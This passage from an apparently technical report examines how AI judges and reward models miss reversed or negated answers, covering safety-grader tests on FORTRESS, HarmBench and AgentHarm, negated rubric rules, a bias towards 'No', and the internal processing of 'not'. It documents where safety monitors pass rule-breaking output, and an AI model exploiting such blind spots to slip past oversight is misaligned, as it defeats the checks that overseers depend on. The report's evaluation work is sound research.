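| The answer does not reveal the password. | Yes | No |
| The answer reveals the password. | No | Yes |

A judge that overlooks a "not" in either the answer or the criterion reaches the wrong verdict, unless it overlooks one in both and the errors cancel. If it misreads the answer with probability $p$ and the criterion with probability $q$, independently, its verdict is wrong with probability $p + q - 2pq$, which is 18% when $p$ and $q$ are both 10%.

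The table also shows why a tendency to answer "No" matters. A judge that always answered "No" would flag every answer as a leak under the first criterion but clear every answer, including the leaks, under the second.

### RAND's tests of four judges

RAND, an American research institute, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with its *Judge Reliability Harness* in early 2026. Three of the four benchmarks it used concern safety. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers requests for harmful content, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. RAND did not test reversals on the fourth, PERSUADE, which consists of student essays.

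The label flip is the test closest to a reversing edit. A language model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, or so that the correct verdict changes, while keeping the topic and general structure. Other tests paraphrase the answer, change its length, or alter only its spacing and indentation, none of which should change the verdict. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict.

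| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Layout changes (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% |
| Identical copies | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The label flip had the lowest average of the eight FORTRESS tests, and individual judges got between 30% and 70% of the flips right. On HarmBench, their scores ranged from 53% to 80%, and the judges did worse on layout changes than on reversals. An overall average can hide this weakness. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 78.8% across the FORTRESS tests but got no more than 70% of the label flips right.

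Comparing label flips with paraphrases better shows how much the judges reacted to meaning. A judge that gave both versions the same verdict would be right about only one of them, so its two rates would add up to 100%. The averages add up to 107.5% on FORTRESS and 135% on HarmBench. The FORTRESS judges were only 7.5 percentage points more likely to give a verdict after a change that called for it than after one that did not.

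Flaws in the edits may partly explain these results. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when dangerous content triggered safety errors in Gemini, GPT-4o mini checked its own edits. Human reviewers then accepted every FORTRESS and HarmBench edit unchanged. A model trained to avoid harmful text may have written "harmful" versions that were fairly harmless. If so, a judge was right to pass them. The low paraphrase score on FORTRESS also suggests that some rewrites changed more than the wording.

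The samples were small. The *Judge Reliability Harness* paper reports ten items per benchmark, although the HarmBench scores look like fractions of fifteen. A label flip is a rewrite that may change far more than a "not", which should make the reversal easier to notice. If the rewrites were sound, an average of 50% is therefore a poor result.

For the AgentHarm test, the researchers edited 16 agent transcripts so that each broke the rubric. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of them correctly (87.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly (68.75%). A difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the judges. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus in this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with its score.

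Another 16 transcripts were edited in the opposite direction, so that the agent satisfied the rubric. Opus, GPT-4o and Llama each judged 15 of these correctly, and Gemini judged 12 correctly. So Opus tended to miss violations, while Gemini more often flagged acceptable work, though the counts are again tiny.

Surprisingly, judges did better on long transcripts than on single answers. Human reviewers had changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 rule-breaking transcripts, largely because safety training limited what GPT-4o would write. Their corrections probably made the violations clearer, which fits the suspicion that some of the unedited FORTRESS flips were weak.

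Developers have since replaced all of these judges, but newer ones also pass work that breaks a rule. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists a case in which GPT-5.4 checked whether a programmer had merged similar software tests. It found some merged tests, overlooked the repetitive ones that remained and marked the rule as satisfied. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that covered other years, although it was supposed to stay entirely within 2019 to 2023. Both judges accepted work that only partly followed the rule. The list doesn't show how often such errors occur.

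### Negation inside the rule

Safety rules are often prohibitions, and rubrics also contain criteria that describe a fault, so meeting them counts against an answer. Prompts for AI judges devote a good deal of space to these cases. *RubricHub* (2026) includes a prompt with the example of a chatbot correctly answering that smoking is bad for you. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the judge should mark it as not met. The instructions in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, state several times that an answer loses points for meeting a negative criterion. The judge prompt in *PRISM* (2026) gives no credit for reporting "should not do X" when the true instruction was "should do X". These warnings suggest that developers expect judges to confuse opposites like these, but they don't show how often it happens.

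Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave judges the same rules in affirmative and negated forms. They had Claude write both forms of 12 rules for counsellors. For example, "The counselor, in the counselor's final turn, summarizes what was discussed" became a rule that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Six low-cost models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, applied the rules to 60 counselling conversations and 144 short constructed dialogues, all in Korean.

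A model's verdict differed between the two forms in 12.1% of cases when the rules were in English and 14.1% when they were in Korean. If the forms are equivalent, at least one verdict is wrong whenever the two differ. The average error rate must then be at least half the disagreement rate, or about 6% in English, and this minimum can be calculated without human labels.

However, the two forms are not always equivalent. One rule requires the counsellor to ask a question before giving the first advice, and its negated form forbids giving advice without asking one first. A counsellor who asks nothing and gives no advice complies with the second form but arguably not with the first, so some of the changed verdicts may be defensible. Nobody checked the wording by hand before the experiment.

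Models differed widely on the constructed dialogues. The rates below include a second comparison, between rules that began with a condition ("If the client has not asked for advice...") and rules that ended with the matching exception.

| Judge | Verdict changed, English rules | Verdict changed, Korean rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 11.5% |
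| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 15.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that could reason before answering, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated English rules, but changed it in 3.5% of cases with the Korean rules. It failed to return 9.5% of its verdicts, mostly because its reasoning reached the length limit, and the missing cases may have been the hard ones. Even so, a strong current judge probably makes few errors of this kind in English.

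In one conversation, the counsellor summarised at the end, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly judged that the affirmative rule was met. Under the negated Korean rule, it returned "violated" and gave the counsellor's summary as the reason. It described the conversation accurately but reversed the rule's meaning, so an overseer who checked only whether the description was accurate would have missed the error.

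Agreement between models from different companies rose somewhat when the judges wrote a reason before the verdict, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. All of the negated rules were double negatives like "does not finish without", which people also find awkward. A rule with only one negation, such as "The answer does not reveal the password", is probably easier.

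*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024 as a judge by reversing the criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict usually stayed the same, and nearly all of the unchanged verdicts were negative. The judge found that the answer failed both the original criterion and its opposite in 82.4% of cases for Gemma's answers and 64.7% for Llama's, and that it satisfied both in only 0.8% and 3.1%, respectively.

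That could be a preference for negative verdicts, but some of those verdicts may be correct. An answer that never mentions an ambulance fails both "advises the patient to call an ambulance" and "advises the patient not to call an ambulance". A fair test needs pairs of criteria where exactly one must be true, such as "mentions an ambulance" and "does not mention an ambulance".

In the same study, a classifier that read only the criterion, and never the answer, predicted the judge's verdict with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that got a negative verdict. A judge that reacted to those words would produce this pattern, but so would a perfect judge if criteria containing "fails" describe faults that most answers don't have.

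### A high threshold or a preference for "No"

A judge that often answers "No" may need a lot of evidence before it says "Yes", or it may be biased towards the word "No". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated these explanations by reversing the question. Their questions were about using tools rather than grading answers. A typical one describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice.

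Every question has an evidence score $\Delta U$ from −3 to 3, which measures how much closer the tool brings things to normal. The humidifier scores 2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The researchers fitted each model's answers to the curve

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\big(a(\Delta U - \tau)\big),$$

where $a$ measures how well the model tells good uses from bad ones and $\tau$ is the score at which "Yes" and "No" become equally likely. A model with a high $\tau$ seems reluctant to approve of anything.

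They then asked the same questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" became the answer in favour of the tool. A model that needs strong evidence should be just as reluctant as before, and now answer "Yes" more often. A model that favours the word "No" should suddenly approve of nearly everything. If $\tau_d$ is the threshold on the evidence and $b$ the preference for "No", the two wordings give

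$$\tau_{\text{wise}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{mistake}} = \tau_d - b.$$

As with the margins for adding and removing "not", half the sum of the two gives $\tau_d$ and half the difference gives $b$.

With the ordinary wording, GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-14B seemed almost equally reluctant to recommend tools. They answered "Yes" to 20% and 23% of the questions, although "Yes" was correct for half, and their values of $\tau$ were 2.56 and 2.62. Averaged over three reversed wordings, GLM's threshold was −0.86 and its preference for "No" was 3.42, so its apparent reluctance came entirely from its preference for that word. Qwen3-14B had a threshold of 2.04 and a preference of 0.58, so it really was reluctant to recommend tools.

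Of the 16 models tested, GLM and three Qwen3.5 models mostly answered "No" whichever way the question was asked. Both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and the larger Qwen3.5-27B did this, so greater size did not prevent it. The other twelve models had a positive threshold even after the researchers corrected for the preference for a word, although several of these estimates were unstable because the reversed questions gave noisier results.

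These results come from open models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning moved $\tau$ about one unit closer to zero for the three Qwen3.5 models, but Dong and colleagues tested this only with the ordinary wording, so it isn't clear whether reasoning reduced the preference for "No". As expected, JEV, which returns probabilities instead of text, had no measurable preference for either word ($b = -0.20 \pm 0.24$).

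The method also applies to safety graders with little change. A developer can ask a judge whether an answer follows a rule and, in a separate call, whether it breaks the rule. If the judge answers "No" to both questions in many clear cases, the wording of the question is affecting its verdicts. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the safety judges that developers use.

### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

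Related evidence comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which asked 16 models for their opinions on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two longer versions also mentioned the goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counted as support for the action.

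If $P_f$ is the share of responses that support the action under wording $f$, the Negation Sensitivity Index is

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f.$$

The index is 0 for a model whose support never changes and 1 for a model that goes from no support to full support. GPT-5.1 had the lowest index at 0.18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.71, and two small open models tied for the highest at 0.86. The index's name is slightly misleading because the longer versions change more than the negation. Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it, which also suggests that reasoning helps.

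The two short wordings isolate the effect of "not". Four small open models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals. If their answers were consistent, the two rates would add up to about 100%. Elkins and Chun call this negation blindness, but a preference for the word "disagree" would produce the same pattern. In the robbery dilemma, American commercial models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time and with "should not rob" 2% of the time. Overlooking "not" can't explain this gap, because it would have produced similar rates.

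The models' reasons suggest a third explanation, which is that some models made a sensible judgment but attached the wrong word to it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the counselling rule. Two people read 198 responses, including 102 that the scoring rule had counted as support for the action. In 39 of the 102, the model did not support the action, and in 25 of those 39 its reasoning opposed it. Some models had apparently answered "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" because they disapproved of robbery. This is compatible with *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), in which models reacted to negation internally even when their answers did not show it.

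The study is only indirect evidence about graders. The models it tested chose between courses of action in dilemmas without an agreed answer, and Elkins and Chun caution that it doesn't test whether models obey prohibitions. The models also had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons, whereas many AI judges give their reasons first.

One part of the study did test AI judges. GPT-4o mini sorted the same 198 responses into five categories: supporting the action, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, being uncertain, and refusing to answer. It matched the human label 81.3% of the time, but its F1 scores were 0.88 for each of the first two categories and 0 for the other three, an average of 0.35. The newer GPT-5 mini, given the same prompt, used only two of the five categories. A safety grader that did this would record a refusal as support or opposition.

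## Reversals a judge cannot see without the source

A judge can miss a reversal because it lacks the information that would reveal it. "The contract permits subletting" and "The contract does not permit subletting" are equally fluent, and a judge that has only the answer can't tell which is true. A judge can also overlook an error that it had the means to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this when it reversed the meaning of the counselling rule, even though it had both the rule and the conversation.

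A stronger model would not help. Suppose half of the contracts in a test permit subletting and half forbid it, and the judge grades both answers for each contract. Without the contract, it flags "permits" as wrong with some probability $a$ and "does not permit" with some probability $b$, whichever is true. It therefore flags a share $(a+b)/2$ of the wrong answers and the same share of the right ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of wrong answers that a judge flags and the share of right answers that it leaves alone:

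$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{a+b}{2} + \left(1-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Real contracts are not split so evenly. If 80% of leases forbade subletting, a judge that always preferred "does not permit" would have a pair accuracy of 80% without reading any of the leases, but it would be wrong about every lease that allows subletting.

A judge's general knowledge is more useful when the same answer holds for every patient, as with sildenafil and nitroglycerin. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. With no source document, and so relying on general knowledge alone, the judge caught 51.3% of the texts that contained an error, at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

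### The same judges with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested judges on seven public datasets and varied only what they showed each judge. One example comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages. The user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey on their home, and the assistant answered that the passages did not give enough information. A judge that had only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

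The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. On 1,100 of these claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. Having the document made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

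With the document, Gemini wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims, down from 43% without it. These rates and its balanced accuracy imply that it flagged about 58% of the unsupported claims without the document and 74% with it. Gemini therefore failed to flag about a quarter of the unsupported claims even when it had the evidence, and most of those failures were probably oversights.

A judge without the source may also flag almost everything. When Gemini checked sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the incorrect ones but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect ones and 31% of the correct ones. Gemini missed fewer incorrect sentences without the article, even though it could barely tell them from correct ones.

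Checking whether an answer contradicts itself does not make up for a missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added this check to a judge without the source, the share of RAGTruth errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because the answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

These RAGTruth figures are less certain than those from LLM-AggreFact because a small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints referred to a marked error. Under a stricter matching rule based on quoted text, giving the judge the source did not increase the share of errors it found. LLM-AggreFact needs no such matching because the judge's verdict is compared directly with the human label.

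### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge seldom needs the whole document. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge had the source without those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

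For a question about subletting, the subletting clause may therefore be enough. But the search may find the general rule and miss an exception several pages later. A judge would then have a relevant passage that supports the wrong answer.

Adding unrelated documents reduced accuracy less than supplying the wrong source. Mixing the right source with up to ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Supplying the source for a different question instead led to 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when no source was given.

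A reference answer helped judges in FBI, but it can't always replace the source. When the judge of news summaries had a correct human-written summary as well as the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. A summary leaves out many true facts, and the judge apparently treated their absence as evidence against them. On questions with one correct answer, a reference worked better than the source (91.9% balanced accuracy versus 85.2%). A reference is therefore most useful for detecting a reversal when it addresses the reversed claim.

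### Oversights when the source is available

When judges do have the source, explicit negations seem to be among the easier errors to find. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, a benchmark of 6,348 edited summaries that judges compare with the original documents. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 92.7% on inserted negations, 82.2% on changed names and phrases, and 81.3% on words replaced with their antonyms. Every other language model tested also did better on negations than on antonyms.

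However, many of the summaries contained several edits, which gave the judge more chances to find one. Average balanced accuracy across all the models rose from 59.2% for summaries with one type of edit to 74.1% for those with four. *SummExecEdit* (2024) makes the same criticism and uses a single controlled edit. The SummEdits negations were also all insertions, so the result doesn't show how well judges notice a deleted "not".

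GPT-4's balanced accuracy on the whole benchmark was 82.4%, compared with 90.9% for people. GPT-4's score rose to 88.9% when it could also see the unedited summary. The document already contained the necessary evidence, so most of GPT-4's shortfall came from failing to spot the discrepancy.

More recent judges can still overlook a change when the topic stays the same. *FACTWASH* (2026) is about AI systems that turn hearsay into fact when they rewrite a source as a short note for later use. A judge that had both texts passed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had called misleading. One of its explanations was that the note "accurately captures the *core fact*". A larger model did better but still missed some. A full reversal changes the core fact and should be easier to catch, but a judge that checks only whether both texts have the same topic could miss that too.

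### Entailment models as judges

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$) or does neither ($p_n$). The three probabilities add up to 1. A developer can use the model as a judge by supplying the source as the first text and a claim from the answer as the second.

This suits reversals because a reversed claim should contradict the source, not just go beyond it. Suppose a lease says the tenant may sublet the flat, and the developer scores each claim by $p_e - p_c$. A perfect model would give "The contract permits subletting" a score of 1, an unsupported claim such as "The contract permits pets" a score of 0, and the reversal of the first claim a score of −1. The reversal causes the largest possible drop, although it changes very few words.

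Older models often failed to score the correct summary higher. On the BUMP minimal pairs, Ma and colleagues found that two entailment-based metrics, SummaC and FactCC, did so in 68.4% and 59.5% of pairs, respectively.

Kumar and colleagues got much better results by linking each claim to several pieces of evidence in a graph and looking for patterns of support and conflict. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model that also had the source. It raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with the language model's 7.5. Without the graph, the method's entailment model compared texts in pairs and found only 64% of errors. Its median confidence that the source supported a claim was almost as high for claims with a marked error (98.6%) as for claims from error-free answers (99.5%).

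The method failed when answers paraphrased their sources. On another dataset of summaries, it flagged 96% of the incorrect ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. On LLM-AggreFact it reached 62.1%, well below the language models that had the document. The method could therefore flag a correct answer that describes subletting as "renting your flat to someone else".

Entailment checkers can also report a contradiction when the source doesn't settle the claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested one on 1,025 scientific claims with insufficient evidence. It labelled 978 of them as supported or contradicted, largely because its decision rule compared only the probability of entailment ($p_e$) with the probability of contradiction ($p_c$). A claim with a 95% probability of being neither could still count as contradicted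 if $p_c$ was 4% and $p_e$ was 1%.

If a lease does not mention subletting, a judge should report that neither version of the answer has support. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recommends a similar rule for judging research ideas, under which a claim counts as unsupported if a search finds no match for it, even if nothing refutes it.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the task

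A judge without the relevant information can do more harm when a model revises its answers on the judge's advice. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses and revised them using criticism from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw either the response alone or the response with its instruction. In a control condition, the models received only a request to revise.

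The researchers repeated the experiment on HaluEval questions, giving the judge the question but not the source, and on GSM8K math problems, giving it the solution but not the problem. The table shows the share of requirements met for IFEval and the share of correct answers for the other two datasets.

| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
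| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Request to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, when the models followed advice from the judge that could not see the instruction, they fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that they had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the other 146 broke as side effects of changes made for other reasons. When the models were simply asked to revise, they fixed 98 requirements and broke 56, since they still had the instruction and could check their work against it.

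A judge might well see the user's request without the system prompt, which holds the developer's rules, though few developers would hide the whole instruction. In a follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw the request without its checkable requirements, and its feedback still reduced the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

Among the other datasets, a bare request to revise did about as badly as the judge's advice on HaluEval and much worse on GSM8K. Revision can damage correct answers when the model has nothing to check them against. A judge without the lease may object to a true statement about subletting, and the model may then change it to say the opposite.

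Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. The successful predictions included the advantage of having the source, but most of the numerical predictions derived from their theory failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote them.

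### Whether a deleted "not" behaves like an omission

Having the source helps judges with some errors more than others. Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that sells evaluation tools, tested judges on notes summarising medical consultations and gave them the full transcripts. In 293 pairs of notes, one version lacked a fact the transcript established. In another 202 pairs, one version had a statement added or altered. The judges were all the same model, run in eight configurations with different instructions, answer formats and numbers of attempts.

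The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of the pairs with added or altered statements (counting ties as half), but in only 50–63% of the pairs with omissions, which is close to guessing. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript.

Deleting a "not" changes a claim instead of removing it. If a note reads "The patient does not have chest pain", removing "does not" and adjusting the verb leaves "The patient has chest pain", a false statement that the judge can check against the transcript. Removing the whole sentence leaves no statement to check. By the study's definitions, the first edit is an alteration and the second is an omission, so a judge with the transcript should catch the reversal far more often than the omission. However, the study did not report negations separately, so the rate for reversals could differ from the 79–94% range.

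Some omissions reverse the advice. "You can take sildenafil, but not while you use nitroglycerin" becomes dangerous without the words after the comma, although what remains is true for many people.

The judge caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The best of the eight original configurations caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%.

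The same approach can make a judge worse at finding false statements. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by how many of the listed facts they contained, the flawed note scored lower in only 66.1% of the pairs with added or altered statements. Adding an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the note. A reversal should lower the score, but only if the judge checks what the note says about chest pain, not just whether it mentions chest pain.

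### Natural and constructed errors

Researchers planted all the errors in these pairs of notes, whereas AI assistants made the RAGTruth errors while answering questions. In the RAGTruth example about building costs, an assistant wrongly said that its source didn't contain the answer. These natural errors make it less likely that seeing the source helps judges only because of how researchers plant mistakes. But they rarely differ from a correct answer by a single "not", so they can't be used to estimate how often judges miss reversals.

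Thresholds set on constructed tests transfer poorly to real notes. Fox and colleagues applied their two fact-listing methods to 261 notes written by commercial AI products. Compared with the constructed tests, the first method's detection rate rose from 24.6% to 51.7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. The second method's detection rate rose from 36.9% to 85.1%, and its false alarm rate from 6.2% to 44.2%. Real notes leave out many more facts than a constructed note with one planted gap, and some of the false alarms may be omissions that the notes' reviewers had not recorded.

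## How language models process negation

Some AI judges miss a reversal even when they have the source text that contradicts the edited answer. The cause may be the language model inside the evaluator. Researchers have studied negation more closely in ordinary language models than in evaluators, and have traced how those models process the word "not" to produce an answer.

Reward models and AI judges are language models with a scoring layer or a grading prompt added, so they may share any difficulty language models have with negation.

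The studies below are indirect evidence about reward models, because preference training could change how a reward model responds to "not". They also put the negation in the question, whereas the edits this report considers are made to the answer being judged.

### Sensitivity without accuracy

*How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open models on pairs of unfinished sentences. The models had about 7 billion parameters each and had not been trained to follow instructions. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should end with a word like "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should end with a word like "dog". The researchers wrote each of 162 questions in four templates, which gave 648 pairs.

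A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For a prompt $P$, let

$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(\text{dog}) - \ell_P(\text{frog}),$$

where $\ell_P$ is the logit. The model gets the negated prompt $P_-$ right if $\Delta(P_-) > 0$. It counts as sensitive to the negation if $\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$, where $P_+$ is the affirmative prompt. Suppose "frog" leads by 6 points after the affirmative prompt and by 1 point after the negated one. The model has reacted strongly to "not", but its answer is still an amphibian.

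| Model | Affirmative prompts right | Negated prompts right | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The models got only about half of the negated prompts right, although "not" nearly always shifted their preference in the right direction. In saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then recovered, as if the model had first learned a habit of giving the affirmative answer. This pattern suggests that the accuracy near 50% was not the result of guessing.

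A model can score well on sensitivity without taking account of what "not" means. "Frog" has a large lead after the affirmative prompt, so anything that weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog" would count as a success. The researchers checked that the shift was larger than for randomly chosen pairs of words, but random words have no such lead, so the check doesn't rule out this explanation.

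A reward model passes a minimal pair if removing "not" moves its score in the right direction by any amount, so its task resembles the sensitivity measure. The task of a yes-or-no judge is closer to the accuracy measure, because its verdict changes only if the edit pushes it across a threshold. If evaluators inherited both patterns, reward models would rank most reversed answers correctly but by small margins, while yes-or-no judges would often give both versions the same verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly.

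### What happens inside the model

The models' internal states give better evidence that they process the meaning of "not". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier could detect from the state at the word "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4.

Around layer 14, the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, carried new information to the end of the prompt. The researchers converted the heads' output into the words it made more likely. For "not a gas" these included "solid", for "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". A second language model found such words for more than 80% of the prompts. For more than 30%, it found words for the denied concept among those the heads made less likely. The researchers conclude that the model mainly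 builds a representation of the alternative and, to a lesser extent, suppresses the denied concept. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because many more words count as evidence for "not in Asia" than for "Asia".

A few layers later, other heads partly reversed this effect by promoting words like "frog" that often occur near "amphibian". To test the influence of these later heads, the researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could draw only on itself and the marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best layer in each model, chosen on the same prompts.

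A reward model calculates its score from the state its last layers produce. If the same attention heads remain after preference training, that state could contain both the correct reading of "not" and the association that counteracts it.

### Models that repeat the original answer

Newer and larger models make similar mistakes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* introduces 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered the original prompt correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

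The table shows the repetition rates for five of the eight models. The rate for each of the three kinds of question is an average over two datasets. The questions about invented people and places came with supporting documents. Llama can't process pictures.

| Model | Real-world facts | Invented worlds | Pictures | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 44% | 25% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 49% | 29% | 40% |
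| Qwen3.5 9B | 46% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 71% | n/a | 71% |

Size helped within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 37% for the largest. Neither commercial model had a lower rate than the largest Gemma 3 model.

Some of these repetitions may be reasonable. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful reader could take "not" for a typo and answer "Madrid". The researchers removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones.

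A model that fails to act on a negation can still grade some things well. GPT-5.6 Luna was both a subject of the study and its AI judge. When it judged whether two answers were the same, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 100 of 102 cases.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were confident in it. They also tended to reuse certain replacements, such as "Paris" for questions about capitals, and were especially likely to fail when their usual replacement was the answer they had to avoid. By contrast, an evaluator might make fewer errors when it is confident, since firm knowledge of a drug interaction would help it detect reversed advice.

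When Gemma 3 12B failed to handle a negation, it still adjusted for it internally, but too weakly. One attention head normally gathers information from words like "Spain" that point to the original answer. Negation reduced the share of the head's attention on those words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the change that negation caused in a selected set of neurons made the model give a different answer in about 41% of the failed cases.

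The two studies give different causes. The first points to separate heads that promote associated words late in the process, and the second points to the weakness of the correction itself. Both explanations could be true, and both studies found that the model had registered the "not". How models do this may vary. When the average change caused by negation at one layer was subtracted in Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer 41.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The same operation at the same layer had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

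Training can strengthen the correction. For each question $x$ and its negated form $x_-$, the researchers exaggerated the change that the model already made,

$$\tilde\ell = \ell(x) + \beta\big[\ell(x_-) - \ell(x)\big], \qquad \beta \ge 1,$$

and increased $\beta$ until some other word beat the original answer. The required lead was larger where the model had been more confident. They then trained Gemma 3 12B to match the result on one dataset of facts. On the other five datasets, the share of answers that changed rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and nearly all the new answers were still of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital.

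Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed 99.2% of the answers on those five datasets. But it taught the model to avoid the original answer without teaching it what to say instead, so only 52.6% of the new answers were of the right kind, down from 96.6% before training.

### Believing what a document denies

A model can also miss a denial in the text it is trained on, which Mayne and colleagues (2026) call negation neglect. They fine-tuned language models on documents that presented a claim as false, with warnings at the beginning and end, and the models still treated the claim as true afterward. This is likely because such training teaches a model to predict every word of a document, including the sentences that state the claim. The warnings are a small part of the text, and the model can learn to reproduce them without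 applying them to the rest.

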